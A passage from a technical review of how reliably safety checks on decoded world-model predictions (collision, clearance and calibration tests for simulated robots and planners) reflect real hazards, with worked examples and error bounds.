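| Cart pole (10, 20, 30 steps) | 3–15% | 17–34% | 28–46% |
| Donkey Car (30, 60, 90 steps) | 25–41% | 27–37% | 37–48% |

At the longest horizons, every predictor missed more than a quarter of the unsafe futures. Here too, a predictor can have a high F1 and still miss many of them. On the cart pole at 30 steps, the direct predictor built on a convolutional network had an F1 of 95.21% but missed 34.39% of the hazards.

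On the racing car, the four latent forecasters missed 34% to 36% of hazards at 180 steps, compared with 43% to 54% for the direct predictors. But three of the four had a lower F1 than any direct predictor, which suggests that they rejected more safe futures. On the cart pole and the Donkey Car, neither approach was consistently better at the longest horizon. In 2023, Mao and colleagues found that direct predictors did better at long horizons. The later conclusion that forecasting is better is based mainly on one new model, a transformer that stores each image as a sequence of discrete codes.

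Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For the Donkey Car, this new model and the convolutional direct predictor have the same F1 at both 60 steps (83.73%) and 90 steps (77.18%), which could be a coincidence but looks more like a copying error.

### What the calibrated probabilities promise

A check can also output a probability of safety instead of a verdict. When these probabilities are well calibrated, about 90% of the futures that receive a score of 0.9 turn out to be safe. Mao and colleagues measure calibration by grouping predictions into bins and finding the gap between the average predicted probability in each bin and the share of cases that were safe. The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

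Raw network scores were often far off. A standard correction, fitted on separate data, reduced the error of the convolutional direct predictor on the racing car at 60 steps from 0.072 to 0.008. The correction helped less for the discrete-code model on the Donkey Car at 90 steps, where the error fell only from 0.221 to 0.146.

Conformal prediction then puts a bound on the remaining gap. The procedure for each bin is:

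1. Draw a group of $N$ cases from the bin at random, with replacement.
2. Compute the gap $\delta$ between the group's average predicted probability and its true share of safe cases.
3. Repeat this $M$ times and sort the gaps.
4. Take the gap at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the bound $c$.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and the 200 groups that the 2023 study used for the racing car, $c$ is the 191st smallest gap. If $q$ is the average prediction and $p$ the true share of safe cases in a new group drawn in the same way, then

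$$P(|q - p| \le c) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

On test data, the bounds held in about 96% of cases for the racing car and the cart pole and 98.5% for the Donkey Car. The bounds averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the Donkey Car.

The guarantee covers the average of a group, not any single prediction. Suppose a group of plans has an average predicted safety of 0.95 and the bound is 0.09. The true share of safe plans could be as low as 0.86, so up to 14 plans in 100 could be unsafe, and the guarantee doesn't identify which ones. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor may not distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones. If 90% of all runs are safe, a predictor that always outputs 0.9 has no calibration error but gives every plan the same score.

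The guarantee also covers only cases like the calibration data, which came from independent trajectories. Repeated checks during one run aren't independent, and the plans a planner selects may not resemble the calibration data.

Mao and colleagues' algorithm fixes the interval width for each bin in advance, so the interval depends only on the predicted probability. If the classifier gives an unfamiliar scene a score of 0.99, that scene gets the same interval as a familiar scene with the same score. Mao and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar trajectories will receive wider intervals, which would alert the controller, but their algorithm doesn't ensure this.

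### Explicit rules on predicted frames and positions

In the 2023 study, Mao and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule on predicted images of the racing car. The car always appears at the same place in the frame, so the rule crops the area around it and uses the average brightness to decide whether the car is on the track. Some predicted frames had inverted colours, with a track lighter than its surroundings. The rule handles these by detecting the inversion from the median brightness of the whole frame.

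They also trained a classifier on images with altered brightness, inverted colours and added blur. The appendix gives results for two versions of the predictor that decodes forecast latents, presumably one for each kind of check, without specifying which is which. The two versions missed 11% and 45% of the hazards at 20 steps, and 18% and 88% at 200 steps.

The test data had equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so we can roughly estimate from the F1 scores at 200 steps how many safe futures passed. The version that missed 18% of the unsafe futures let through only about a quarter of the safe ones. The other let through about 80% of the safe futures and 88% of the unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing. By 200 steps, the forecasts may have been too poor for any check to work, so the test doesn't isolate the rule's errors.

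In their 2024 study of foundation world models, Mao and colleagues applied explicit rules to predicted positions. They represented the state as the objects' centres, which they found with the same segmentation step as in their object-based error score. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, then predicted the next positions from a text description of recent positions and actions. Neither language model was trained on the task, and both are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

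The cart pole is safe if the pole leans less than 45 degrees, and the simulated lunar lander is safe if its horizontal position stays between 8 and 12 on a scale from 0 to 20. The system checks these rules on the predicted coordinates, which avoids decoder errors, but errors in the forecast can still affect the result.

The table shows the missed-hazard rates when each method received eight past frames. For comparison, it includes a conventional world model whose decoded images go to a trained classifier, and a recurrent network (LSTM) trained on 30,000 extra sequences to predict the object positions.

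| Method | Lander, 10 steps | Lander, 60 steps | Falling pole, 10 steps | Falling pole, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded images and trained classifier | 100% | 100% | 7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and rule | 0.6% | 0% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemma and rule | 14% | 26% | 70% | 100% |
| Trained LSTM and rule | 5% | 6% | 8% | 8% |

On the lander, the conventional world model's check passed every unsafe sequence, even though its F1 was between 0.78 and 0.83. GPT-3.5 with the rule missed almost no hazards but rejected many safe sequences, as its F1 of 0.60 at 60 steps shows. The trained LSTM had an F1 of 0 on the lander, despite its good results in the table. It never passed a safe sequence there, so a planner that used it would never find an acceptable plan.

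The pole example shows how a correct rule fails when its input is wrong. At 30 steps, Gemma's predicted angle for a falling pole was off by 30 degrees on average. With an error that large, a pole leaning 60 degrees can be predicted to lean only 30 and pass the 45-degree limit. The average error alone doesn't determine how many hazards the check will miss. The LSTM's average error was larger, at 59 degrees, but it missed only 8% of the hazards, presumably because its errors mostly exaggerated the lean. An evaluation of a decoder for a safety check should therefore measure how often its errors make a state look safer than it is, as well as how large they are.

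### Collision tests on a map that a network has completed

Two preprints from September 2026, *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering* (Zhang, Han and colleagues) and *Diagnosing and Dynamically Filtering Occupancy World Models for Active Mapping* (Zhang, Liang and Zhang), study an explicit collision test that runs on a network's output. They share authors and report the same 25 runs for each kind of map, so they amount to one experiment.

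A simulated robot explores an unknown building with a camera that measures colour and depth. An occupancy network fills in the surfaces that the robot hasn't seen yet. It predicts no future events, so this isn't a rollout, but its output feeds a collision test as a decoded occupancy map would. The planner picks the path

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \sum_{c \in \tau} G(c; O) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Free}(\tau; O) = 1,$$

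where $O$ is the set of points that the planner treats as occupied, $G$ is the amount of new surface it expects to see from camera position $c$, and $\mathrm{Free}$ is the collision test. An error in $O$ can therefore do harm in two ways. A phantom wall may attract the robot because it looks like unexplored surface, and it may also block a clear path. In two camera positions that the planner chose, phantom surfaces accounted for 53.5% and 35.0% of the expected gain.

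Zhang and colleagues kept the planner fixed and changed only the map it received. They reran the exploration for each map, because one different step changes everything the robot sees afterwards. Each run lasted 100 actions, and the runs started from five points in each of five scenes. The table shows the average share of the scene's surface that the robot had seen by the end, and how quickly it reached 70% of its final coverage with the network's map.

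| Map given to the planner | Final coverage | Steps to the 70% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Observed surfaces and the network's predictions | 0.846 | 31.6 |
| Observed surfaces only | 0.839 | 36.2 |
| Network's map without phantom surfaces | 0.842 | 34.1 |
| Network's map with missing surfaces restored | 0.820 | 28.6 |
| True map | 0.877 | 18.9 |

A more accurate map did not reliably improve exploration. Removing the phantom surfaces changed almost nothing. Restoring the missing ones made the robot faster at first but lowered its final coverage. The averages also don't show how much the results differed between starting points. Without the network's predictions, final coverage rose by 0.100 in the five starts where the robot had done worst and fell by 0.050 in the sixteen where it had done best.

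The missing surfaces matter most for safety, but an engineer who judged the maps by final coverage would prefer the network's map without them. Average final coverage also fell by only 0.007 for the robot that used only observed surfaces, even though its test, as the formula is written, treats unseen space as empty and would pass a path through an unseen wall.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a filter for phantom surfaces. It removes a predicted point once the point has been in the camera's field of view at least twice and the robot has measured no surface closer to it than 3% of the scene's size. The filter restores the point if the robot later measures a surface nearby. They tested the filter three times from each of two starting positions where exploration had gone badly. Final coverage rose from 0.309 to 0.472 for one and from 0.836 to 0.958 for the other.

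This filter is risky for a collision test because it doesn't check whether the camera could see the point. If a shelf hides a box and the robot looks at the shelf twice, the filter can delete a correctly predicted box, and the test will then allow a path through it. The 3% tolerance is also coarse. In a 20 m warehouse it is 0.6 m, twice the robot's required clearance. Zhang and colleagues use the same tolerance to decide which predictions are wrong, so a wall drawn 0.5 m from its true position would count as correct. They acknowledge that deleting a point carries a greater safety burden in the collision test than in the exploration score, and suggest requiring stricter evidence for the collision test.

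### What these studies leave unmeasured

Zhang and colleagues leave collisions, path clearance and wrongly deleted points for future tests to report, so their coverage figures can't show how often the collision test approved a dangerous path. The studies of image-controlled systems do report missed hazards, but mostly for trained classifiers. The 2023 study also doesn't separate the pixel rule's errors from those of the forecast.

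For the warehouse robot, the missing experiment would apply the same clearance rule to three images of the same moment: the real camera frame, that frame after encoding and decoding, and the frame decoded from a rollout that began several steps earlier. Comparing each verdict with the true distance would show how many misses come from the detector, how many the decoder adds and how many come from the dynamics model. Even if the check caught every hazard, the test would need about 300 independent unsafe runs to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the check misses fewer than 1% of hazards. With 30 unsafe runs and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

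## Does the decoded output show what the planner acted on?

The planner in LeWorldModel ranks plans by the distance between the last predicted latent and the encoded goal, and a post-hoc decoder does not affect that score. The clearance test uses only the decoder's output. Passing the test is therefore evidence about the chosen plan only if the decoder preserves every feature of the latent state that matters for safety.

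### Two latents with the same picture

Suppose two plans for the warehouse robot both end with its front 0.4 m from the box, but the robot is moving at 0.2 m/s in one and 1.2 m/s in the other. A sharp camera frame doesn't show speed, so a decoder trained to reproduce frames should draw the same picture for both. Both plans then pass with a margin of 0.1 m.

Now the robot brakes as hard as it can, at 1 m/s². From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, which is 0.02 m for the slow robot and 0.72 m for the fast one. The slow robot stops 0.38 m from the box. The fast robot hits the box after 0.4 seconds, at 0.8 m/s.

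No rule applied to the picture can separate these two plans. If $D$ is the decoder and $D(z_1) = D(z_2)$, then $\varphi(D(z_1)) = \varphi(D(z_2))$ for every predicate $\varphi$. The dynamics model receives $z_1$ and $z_2$ directly, so it can predict a collision after one and not after the other. The goal cost can also differ between them, so the planner may choose either plan based on information that the picture doesn't contain.

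If the plan were one step longer, a check on every step would catch the crash, so the gap is at the end of the horizon. An engineer can close it by decoding speed as well as position and requiring

$$d - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0.3,$$

where $a$ is the braking deceleration. The slow plan passes this rule with 0.38 m, and the fast one fails it by a wide margin. Estimating the speed from two decoded frames is less reliable. If the frames are half a second apart and each distance is off by 5 cm in opposite directions, the speed is off by 0.2 m/s. The estimated stopping distance of the fast robot could then be anything from 0.5 m to 0.98 m.

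Speed is also harder to decode than position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider froze three world models and trained small networks to recover physical quantities from their latents, then compared each network's error with that of a control trained on shuffled labels. In most conditions, position error was at most 7% of the control's, while velocity error ranged from 3% to 22%. When they cut LeWorldModel's context from three frames to one, its velocity error rose from about 10% to 130% of the control's, so a single frame's latent was useless for estimating speed. On CartPole, velocity errors were also largest when the system moved fastest, which is when a braking rule most needs accurate speed estimates.

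Other features can disappear in the same way. A linear decoder that maps LeWorldModel's 192-number latent to two coordinates ignores at least 190 independent directions. Moving the latent along any of them leaves the decoded position unchanged but usually changes the latent's distance from the goal latent. An image decoder has far more outputs than inputs, so it could in principle produce a different image for every latent, but training on squared error doesn't reward it for drawing anything that the real frame doesn't show.

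### Two states with the same latent

The encoder can lose information too. Written out, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's two conditions for a faithful world model are

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a, \qquad r \text{ is injective.}$$

Here $s$ is the physical state, $a$ the action, $f$ the real dynamics, $\hat f$ the dynamics model, and $r(s)$ the latent that the encoder computes from the observation of $s$. Injective means that different states never share a latent. If a shadow makes the encoder give the same latent to a box at 0.2 m and a box at 0.4 m, neither the planner nor any decoder can distinguish them. The decoded picture may then accurately represent a latent state that misrepresents the warehouse.

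To measure violations of the first condition, they compare a latent rolled out over $H$ steps with the one the encoder computes from what really happened:

$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H).$$

They call this latent rollout consistency, and it is 100% at every horizon for a faithful model. But a collapsed model, whose latents hardly vary, can also be easy to predict. They therefore test separately whether a decoder can recover the physical state, and warn that good decoding supports the second condition but doesn't guarantee it.

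A decoding score is an average, so it can hide rare errors. Suppose the distance to the box varies with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the decoder is exact except in 1% of frames, where merged latents cause an error of 0.2 m. The mean squared error is $0.01 \times 0.04 = 0.0004$, and $R^2$ is 0.9996. Few people would reject that decoder, even though its error in those frames is twice the margin of our example plan.

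Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also deliberately introduced faults, using the true CartPole simulator in place of a learned dynamics model. When they added noise to the transitions, consistency and reward fell, but the decoding score stayed at a perfect 1 because it came from encoded latents, which the noise didn't affect. When they kept the transitions exact and corrupted the encoder instead, consistency collapsed, but decoding stayed good and reward could stay high, so a low consistency score doesn't prove that control is bad.

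### A decoder receives latents unlike its training data

A post-hoc decoder usually trains on encoded latents and then has to decode predicted ones. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, measure what the change of input adds to the error. They train a small decoder $D$ to recover the physical state from encodings of real frames, freeze it, and apply it to two latents for the same moment:

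$$E_{\text{repr}} = d(D(\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})), s_{t+1}), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d(D(\hat z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}),$$

$$E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}.$$

The function $d$ is the squared error of each physical quantity divided by that quantity's variance, averaged over the quantities. The representation error $E_{\text{repr}}$ is present before the dynamics model runs. The prediction error $E_{\text{pred}}$ is what an engineer would see in the decoded forecast, and the excess is the part the dynamics model adds.

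They applied this to LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks: walking through a doorway (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and moving a cube with a robot arm (OGBench-Cube). The shares in the last column are calculated from the errors they report for the released models.

| Task | Representation error | Prediction error | Share added by the dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 99.7% |
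| PushT | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 22% |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.3% |

On the cube task, the decoded state was off by about half a standard deviation per quantity even when the decoder received an encoding of the real frame. A clearance test there would mostly measure this error. Cheung and He attribute it to the decoder, although an encoder that never stored the information would produce the same numbers. They conclude that their protocol has little power on this task. Someone who looked only at the prediction error would have missed the decoding error and might have blamed the dynamics model.

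A perfect dynamics model has zero excess, but an imperfect one can too. Suppose the box is 0.3 m away. The decoder puts it at 0.4 m when given the encoding of the real frame and at 0.2 m when given the prediction. The squared errors are equal, so the excess is zero, but the decoded positions are 0.2 m apart and only one passes the check.

The excess also partly measures decoder error if predicted latents lie where encodings of real frames never do, because the decoder is then extrapolating. Cheung and He check for this with the latent drift $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|$, the distance between the predicted latent and the encoding of the real next frame, which they compute without the decoder. Across fifteen versions of the PushT model saved during fine-tuning, average excess and average drift had a correlation of 0.85, so the two measures broadly agree when comparing whole models.

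For single transitions on PushT and the cube task, an accurate decoded state was no sign that the latent had stayed close to where it should be. The correlation between decoded-state error and latent error was 0.012 on PushT and −0.007 on the cube task. It was noticeable only on TwoRoom, at 0.34 to 0.59, which Cheung and He think may be because the state there has just two dimensions, both positions. The single-transition figures are the relevant ones for a safety check because it accepts or rejects one plan at a time.

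Measurement noise could explain some of this. On the cube task, the dynamics model adds so little error that the decoder's mistakes would hide any relationship, whereas TwoRoom has by far the most accurate decoder. The test also covers only one step from a real frame, while LeWorldModel's planner looks five steps ahead. Cheung and He say that running the test on whole rollouts would settle how far their result generalises.

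They also found that better decoded predictions didn't reliably lead to better plans. During the first epoch of fine-tuning on PushT, the prediction error fell by 32% and planning success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, the error fell by another 11%, but success barely changed. Each evaluation used only 50 test problems, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. Both prediction and planning were worst where the training data was sparse, with the block near the edge of the table. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 80% of the problems that began there and all of those that began near the centre.

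The obvious remedy for extrapolation is to train the decoder on predicted latents too. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) does this for a version of LeWorldModel with a second, slower planner that picks a latent state partway to the goal for the ordinary planner to aim at. The decoder was trained first on encoded latents and then on both kinds, always with the real later frame as its target. On PushT it reached a PSNR of 36.9 dB from encoded latents and 33.1 dB from predicted ones, so the squared error was still about 2.4 times as large for predictions.

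A decoder trained on pairs of predicted latents and real frames can learn to correct the dynamics model's errors, so its pictures may not show what the planner acted on. Suppose the dynamics model always places the robot 0.1 m too far from the box. The decoder can learn to draw them 0.1 m closer together. This makes its pictures better forecasts, which helps a safety check, but the planner still scores the uncorrected latent. The decoder also learns the correction from recorded actions, so the correction may fail when the planner chooses very different ones.

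### Plans that look right and fail

Search makes this worse, because the planner keeps whichever latents score best, including those that score well by mistake. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts it will succeed but it fails when carried out. On the Wall door task, DINO-WM's success fell from 0.56 to 0.39 as the search went on, and the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that at least one round of the search had solved.

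They tested whether any simple score could separate the failing plans from the working ones. The table gives each score's AUROC on problems solved in an earlier round, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The Cube column gives the results for LeWorldModel moving a cube.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted latent to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
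| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The nearest-neighbour score is the most relevant to a decoder. On Wall, the final predicted latent of every adversarial plan but one lay as close to the training data as a real frame does, and on Cube the same was true for 95% of adversarial plans. A decoder trained on real frames should turn such latents into clean, ordinary pictures. In one example, the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. Tian and colleagues didn't run a collision test on decoded frames, so it is unknown how often these plans would have passed one.

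The Wall failures were traced to a fault in the released training data. In the recorded frames the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions, which the model also learns from, show only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts that an action moves the agent half as far as it really does, although its loss on held-out data looks normal. The search therefore picks actions that are too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82.

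A similar fault in the warehouse would get past the clearance rule. Suppose each unit of command moves the robot 0.2 m, but the model predicts 0.1 m. The robot starts 1 m from the box, and the plan adds up to six units. The model predicts a move of 0.6 m, the decoder draws the box 0.4 m away, and the check passes. The real robot would move 1.2 m if nothing were in the way, so it would hit the box.

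### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' repair uses the planned actions, which the decoded picture leaves out. They train a small inverse-dynamics network on real recordings to estimate the action that led from one latent to the next. They then apply it to the predicted latents of each candidate plan and penalise the plan if the estimates disagree with the planned actions. In the warehouse example, the network would estimate that a move of 0.6 m takes three units of command, but the plan contains six.

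The world models in this test predict one latent per block of five actions, and many different blocks lead from one latent to the next. The network can therefore recover only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted the sum almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.96), whereas a network that tried to predict each action separately did no better than guessing the average (−0.04). With $s(a_t)$ as the sum of block $t$, $g$ as the network and $H$ as the number of blocks, the mismatch is

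$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\|^2.$$

The planner adds this to its predicted cost, after rescaling it so that both terms vary by similar amounts across the candidates. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check. It increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. The table shows the success of the final plan from one search with the cross-entropy method, without replanning. JEPA-WM is another published latent world model.

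| World model and task | Solved problems that the final plan lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helps when the search goes wrong but can otherwise hurt, so Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the loss rate first and not adding the check to sound planners. The search may also find ways around the penalty. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, still far above the 0.28 without it.

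Replanning hides much of the problem. With DINO-WM's usual settings on Wall, which stop each search after 10 rounds and then replan, the success rate was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. An agent that misses the door can try again, but a safety check can't rely on a second attempt, because a robot that has driven into the box has already done the damage.

The round-trip check appeals to safety engineers because it uses information the decoded image can't contain. But it only lowers the rank of inconsistent plans, and Tian and colleagues measured whether plans reached their goals, not whether they caused collisions. A plan whose actions and predicted latents agree can still be wrong, for example if the floor is wet.

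### What researchers learn from decoded rollouts

Diagnosing faults requires less of decoded images than checking safety does, and the images do reveal faults. Bansal and colleagues compare three rows of images for each plan: the real frames, the real frames after encoding and decoding, and the frames decoded from the rollout. If the first two rows differ, they attribute the fault to the decoder. If the first two match but the third differs, they attribute it to the dynamics model.

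On TwoRooms, frames that were encoded and then decoded matched the real ones throughout. The rollout was accurate for the first block of actions, then diverged sharply. In its decoded frames the agent was stuck at the dividing wall, while the real agent went through the doorway. The episode still succeeded because the controller replanned. On the block-pushing task, the errors grew slowly and the decoder's images were blurry, so Bansal and colleagues tell readers to look only at the position and rough shape of the objects.

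They call their decoder "strictly diagnostic". It never influences an action, and none of their main results depends on it. But their method of attributing errors assumes that the decoder is as accurate on predicted latents as on encoded ones. If the decoder extrapolates badly, its errors appear only in the third row, and the method wrongly attributes them to the dynamics model.

Their decoder helped Caselli and colleagues find a planning fault. On PushT with distant goals, the slower planner's subgoals decoded to diffuse pictures in which the block had no clear position. The ordinary planner succeeded 73.3% of the time when its subgoals were latents of real later frames, and 38.7% when the slower planner picked them by unrestricted search and kept replanning. Restricting the search to sequences close to recorded behaviour made the decoded subgoals sharper and raised success to 48.7%.

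The model's prediction errors show how the search went wrong. With recorded actions, the error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. With the planner's actions, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The planner had found a route that the model predicted would end almost exactly on target, but the route passed through an intermediate state that was useless for control. A check that decoded only the end of such a plan would probably find little wrong with it.

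Caselli and colleagues infer from the quality of their decoded predictions that the failures more likely come from planning and the choice of subgoals than from latents that no longer represent the scene. They present this as a sanity check and don't use the decoder for control. The inference is reasonable for the latents they scored, which came from recorded actions, but it is weak evidence about the latents that a search selects.

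Decoded images are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Caselli and colleagues had good reason to investigate a smeared subgoal, even though the decoder could have caused the smear. On Wall, the adversarial plans ended in latents that looked like ordinary training data, and a clean decoded image would not have prompted anyone to investigate.

### Giving the planner the decoded output

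A designer could also make the planner act on the decoded output, so that the score and the check share at least some information. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, keep LeWorldModel frozen and train a small decoder that turns a latent into a list of physical quantities, such as positions. Their planner, LEAP, minimises

$$\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2 + 10\,E_{\text{terminal}},$$

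where $E_{\text{terminal}}$ is the average squared difference between the decoded quantities and those of the goal over the last two steps of the plan.

Over 50 trials on each of four simulated tasks, average success was 91.0% when the planner used the latent cost alone, 52.0% with the decoded cost alone and 96.5% with both. Adding the decoded cost lowered the mismatch between the decoded ending and the goal for the first plan in 89% of trials, though only by 6.7% on average. So some plans that scored well on latent distance had decoded to a slightly wrong ending, and the planner could find better ones when it used both costs.

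The 52.0% suggests that relying on the decoded output alone is risky. With only the decoded cost, success was 96% on TwoRooms but 34% on PushT and 22% on a reaching task. Pham and Bera treat the two terms as complementary. One likely explanation is that the search found latents that the decoder maps to the goal but that don't represent it, just as it finds latents that are close to the goal but unreachable. Pham and Bera didn't test this.

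A clearance rule inside the planning loop is subject to the same pressure, because the planner drops candidates that fail and refines those that pass. Over many rounds, it can drift towards plans whose danger doesn't appear in the decoded output. Pham and Bera state that neither of their terms certifies that a plan stays within the range of the training data.

### Encoding the decoded picture again

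Hansen and Wang's round trip can also test whether a picture contains what the planner used. It decodes the predicted latent $\hat z$ into a picture, then encodes that picture to get a new latent $z'$. If the distance $u = \|\hat z - z'\|$ is small, the picture retains most of what was in the predicted latent. Bansal and colleagues' second row instead starts from a real frame and stops at the decoded picture, so it involves no predicted latent.

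The two plans that end 0.4 m from the box show why the test is useful. Call their last latents $z_1$ and $z_2$. Both decode to the same picture, so both give the same $z'$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|z_1 - z'\| + \|z_2 - z'\| \ge \|z_1 - z_2\|,$$

so at least one of the two distances is half of $\|z_1 - z_2\|$ or more. If the latents differ a lot, the test has to react to at least one of them, although that may be the slow and harmless plan. With LeWorldModel, which encodes each frame separately, the speed is in the sequence of latents, so the engineer would have to decode and re-encode several consecutive frames and compare what the dynamics model predicts next from each version.

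A threshold for $u$ needs a baseline, because decoding and re-encoding even a real frame's latent changes it. On the blurry PushT decoder, that baseline could be large enough to hide a difference in speed. Comparing costs instead of distances may also help. If the predicted latent has a cost of 2 and the re-encoded one a cost of 9, the plan's low cost came from something the decoded image doesn't show or something the decoder got wrong. Either is a reason not to rely on the clearance test for that plan.

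The test does not measure whether the predicted future will happen. An adversarial plan on Wall ends in a latent that resembles a real frame's latent, so it should decode cleanly and re-encode to nearly the same latent. The test can also miss the encoder's blind spots. If the encoder gives almost the same latent to a corridor with a thin post and one without, the decoder can leave the post out and $u$ stays small. An engineer can look for such blind spots by editing real frames, for example by moving the box from 0.4 m to 0.2 m, and measuring how much the latent changes. If it barely changes, a small $u$ is no evidence about clearance.

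Training the decoder to make $u$ small would make the consistency test unreliable. The decoder could store the speed as a faint pattern of pixels that the encoder picks up but the object detector misses. Both plans would then pass the test, while the detector would still measure 0.4 m for each.

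## What must be proved before a passed check says anything about the real system?

A decoded clearance of 0.4 m is informative about the real robot only if the decoded position is close to the true one. If engineers know how large the error can be, they can easily calculate how much spare clearance makes a pass trustworthy. Finding a reliable limit on the error is much harder. Most guarantees proved so far leave out the decoder or cover a narrower system than a robot that plans from camera images.

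### How much spare clearance does the check need?

Suppose the decoder outputs a state vector. Call the real state at some step $x$, the decoded state $\hat x$ and the margin $m$. The argument needs two limits:

- The decoded state is never further than $e$ from the real one, so $\|\hat x - x\| \le e$.
- The margin never changes by more than $L$ per unit of state, so $|m(\hat x) - m(x)| \le L\,\|\hat x - x\|$.

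Together they give

$$m(x) \ge m(\hat x) - L\,\|\hat x - x\| \ge m(\hat x) - Le.$$

If the decoded margin is at least $Le$, the real margin is zero or more, so the real state is safe. The check described so far accepts any decoded margin of zero or more, which is enough only if the decoded state has no error.

For the warehouse robot, $L = 1$, because moving the robot by 0.1 m changes its distance to the box by at most 0.1 m. If the robot's decoded position can be off by up to 0.05 m, the decoded distance must be at least 0.35 m. If the decoder also outputs the position of the box, its error counts too, and two errors of up to 0.05 m require 0.1 m of spare clearance.

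$L$ depends on how the engineer writes the margin. The textbook margin for a round obstacle, $(p^x)^2 + (p^y)^2 - 0.5^2$, changes by about 2 per metre when the vehicle is 1 m from the centre and by about 10 per metre at 5 m, so no single $L$ works everywhere. The braking rule has an $L$ only if the robot has a top speed, because the same speed error causes a larger error in stopping distance at higher speeds. If the decoded speed is 0.2 m/s too low, the computed stopping distance is 0.06 m too short at a decoded speed of 0.2 m/s and 0.26 m too short at 1.2 m/s.

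### How the error grows along a rollout

To bound $e$ for a rollout, the engineer can split it into two parts. Let $z_t$ be the latent that the encoder would compute from the real frame at step $t$, $\hat z_t$ the predicted latent and $D$ the decoder. Then

$$\|D(\hat z_t) - x_t\| \le \|D(z_t) - x_t\| + \|D(\hat z_t) - D(z_t)\| \le r + S\,\|\hat z_t - z_t\|.$$

Here $r$ is the largest representation error, the kind of error Cheung and He measured by encoding real frames and then decoding them. $S$ is the decoder's sensitivity, the most its output can change per unit change in the latent.

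The latent error $\epsilon_t = \|\hat z_t - z_t\|$ starts at zero, because the planner begins with a real frame. Each step then stretches the existing error by at most a factor $K$, the sensitivity of the dynamics model, and adds a new error of at most $n$:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} \le K\epsilon_t + n, \qquad \epsilon_t \le n\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{t-1}) = n\,\frac{K^t - 1}{K - 1}.$$

If $K = 1$, the last expression becomes $nt$. The full limit on the decoded error is

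$$e_t = r + S\,n\,\frac{K^t - 1}{K - 1}.$$

Suppose $n = 0.01$ latent units, $K = 1.2$, $S = 2$ m per latent unit and $r = 0.05$ m. After 10 steps the latent error can reach 0.26 units, which the decoder can turn into 0.52 m, and adding $r$ gives 0.57 m. After 20 steps the total can reach 3.78 m. The table shows the spare clearance for other values of $K$, with everything else unchanged.

| Sensitivity $K$ | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
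|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 m | 0.18 m | 0.23 m |
| 1.0 | 0.15 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| 1.2 | 0.20 m | 0.57 m | 3.78 m |
| 1.5 | 0.31 m | 2.32 m | 133 m |

With $K = 1.2$, the five-step plan that ends 0.4 m from the box no longer passes, because its margin is 0.1 m and it needs 0.20 m. At 20 steps the rule is useless, because it would reject even a robot that stands still 3 m from the box, with a margin of 2.7 m.

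A more accurate decoder barely helps on long rollouts. At step 20, reducing $r$ to zero lowers the required clearance by 5 cm, while reducing $K$ from 1.2 to 1.1 lowers it from 3.78 m to about 1.2 m. Replanning helps more, because every new frame resets the latent error to zero, so the engineer needs the bound only for as long as the robot takes to stop. At 1.2 m/s with a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², stopping takes 1.2 seconds, which rounds up to three half-second steps, and the spare clearance at step 3 is 0.12 m.

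### Why the limits are hard to establish

All four numbers are maxima over every latent state and action the planner might try, but tests on recorded data usually report averages. The decoder in the earlier example, which is exact except for errors of 0.2 m in 1% of frames, has a root-mean-square error of 0.02 m, but $r$ has to be 0.2 m.

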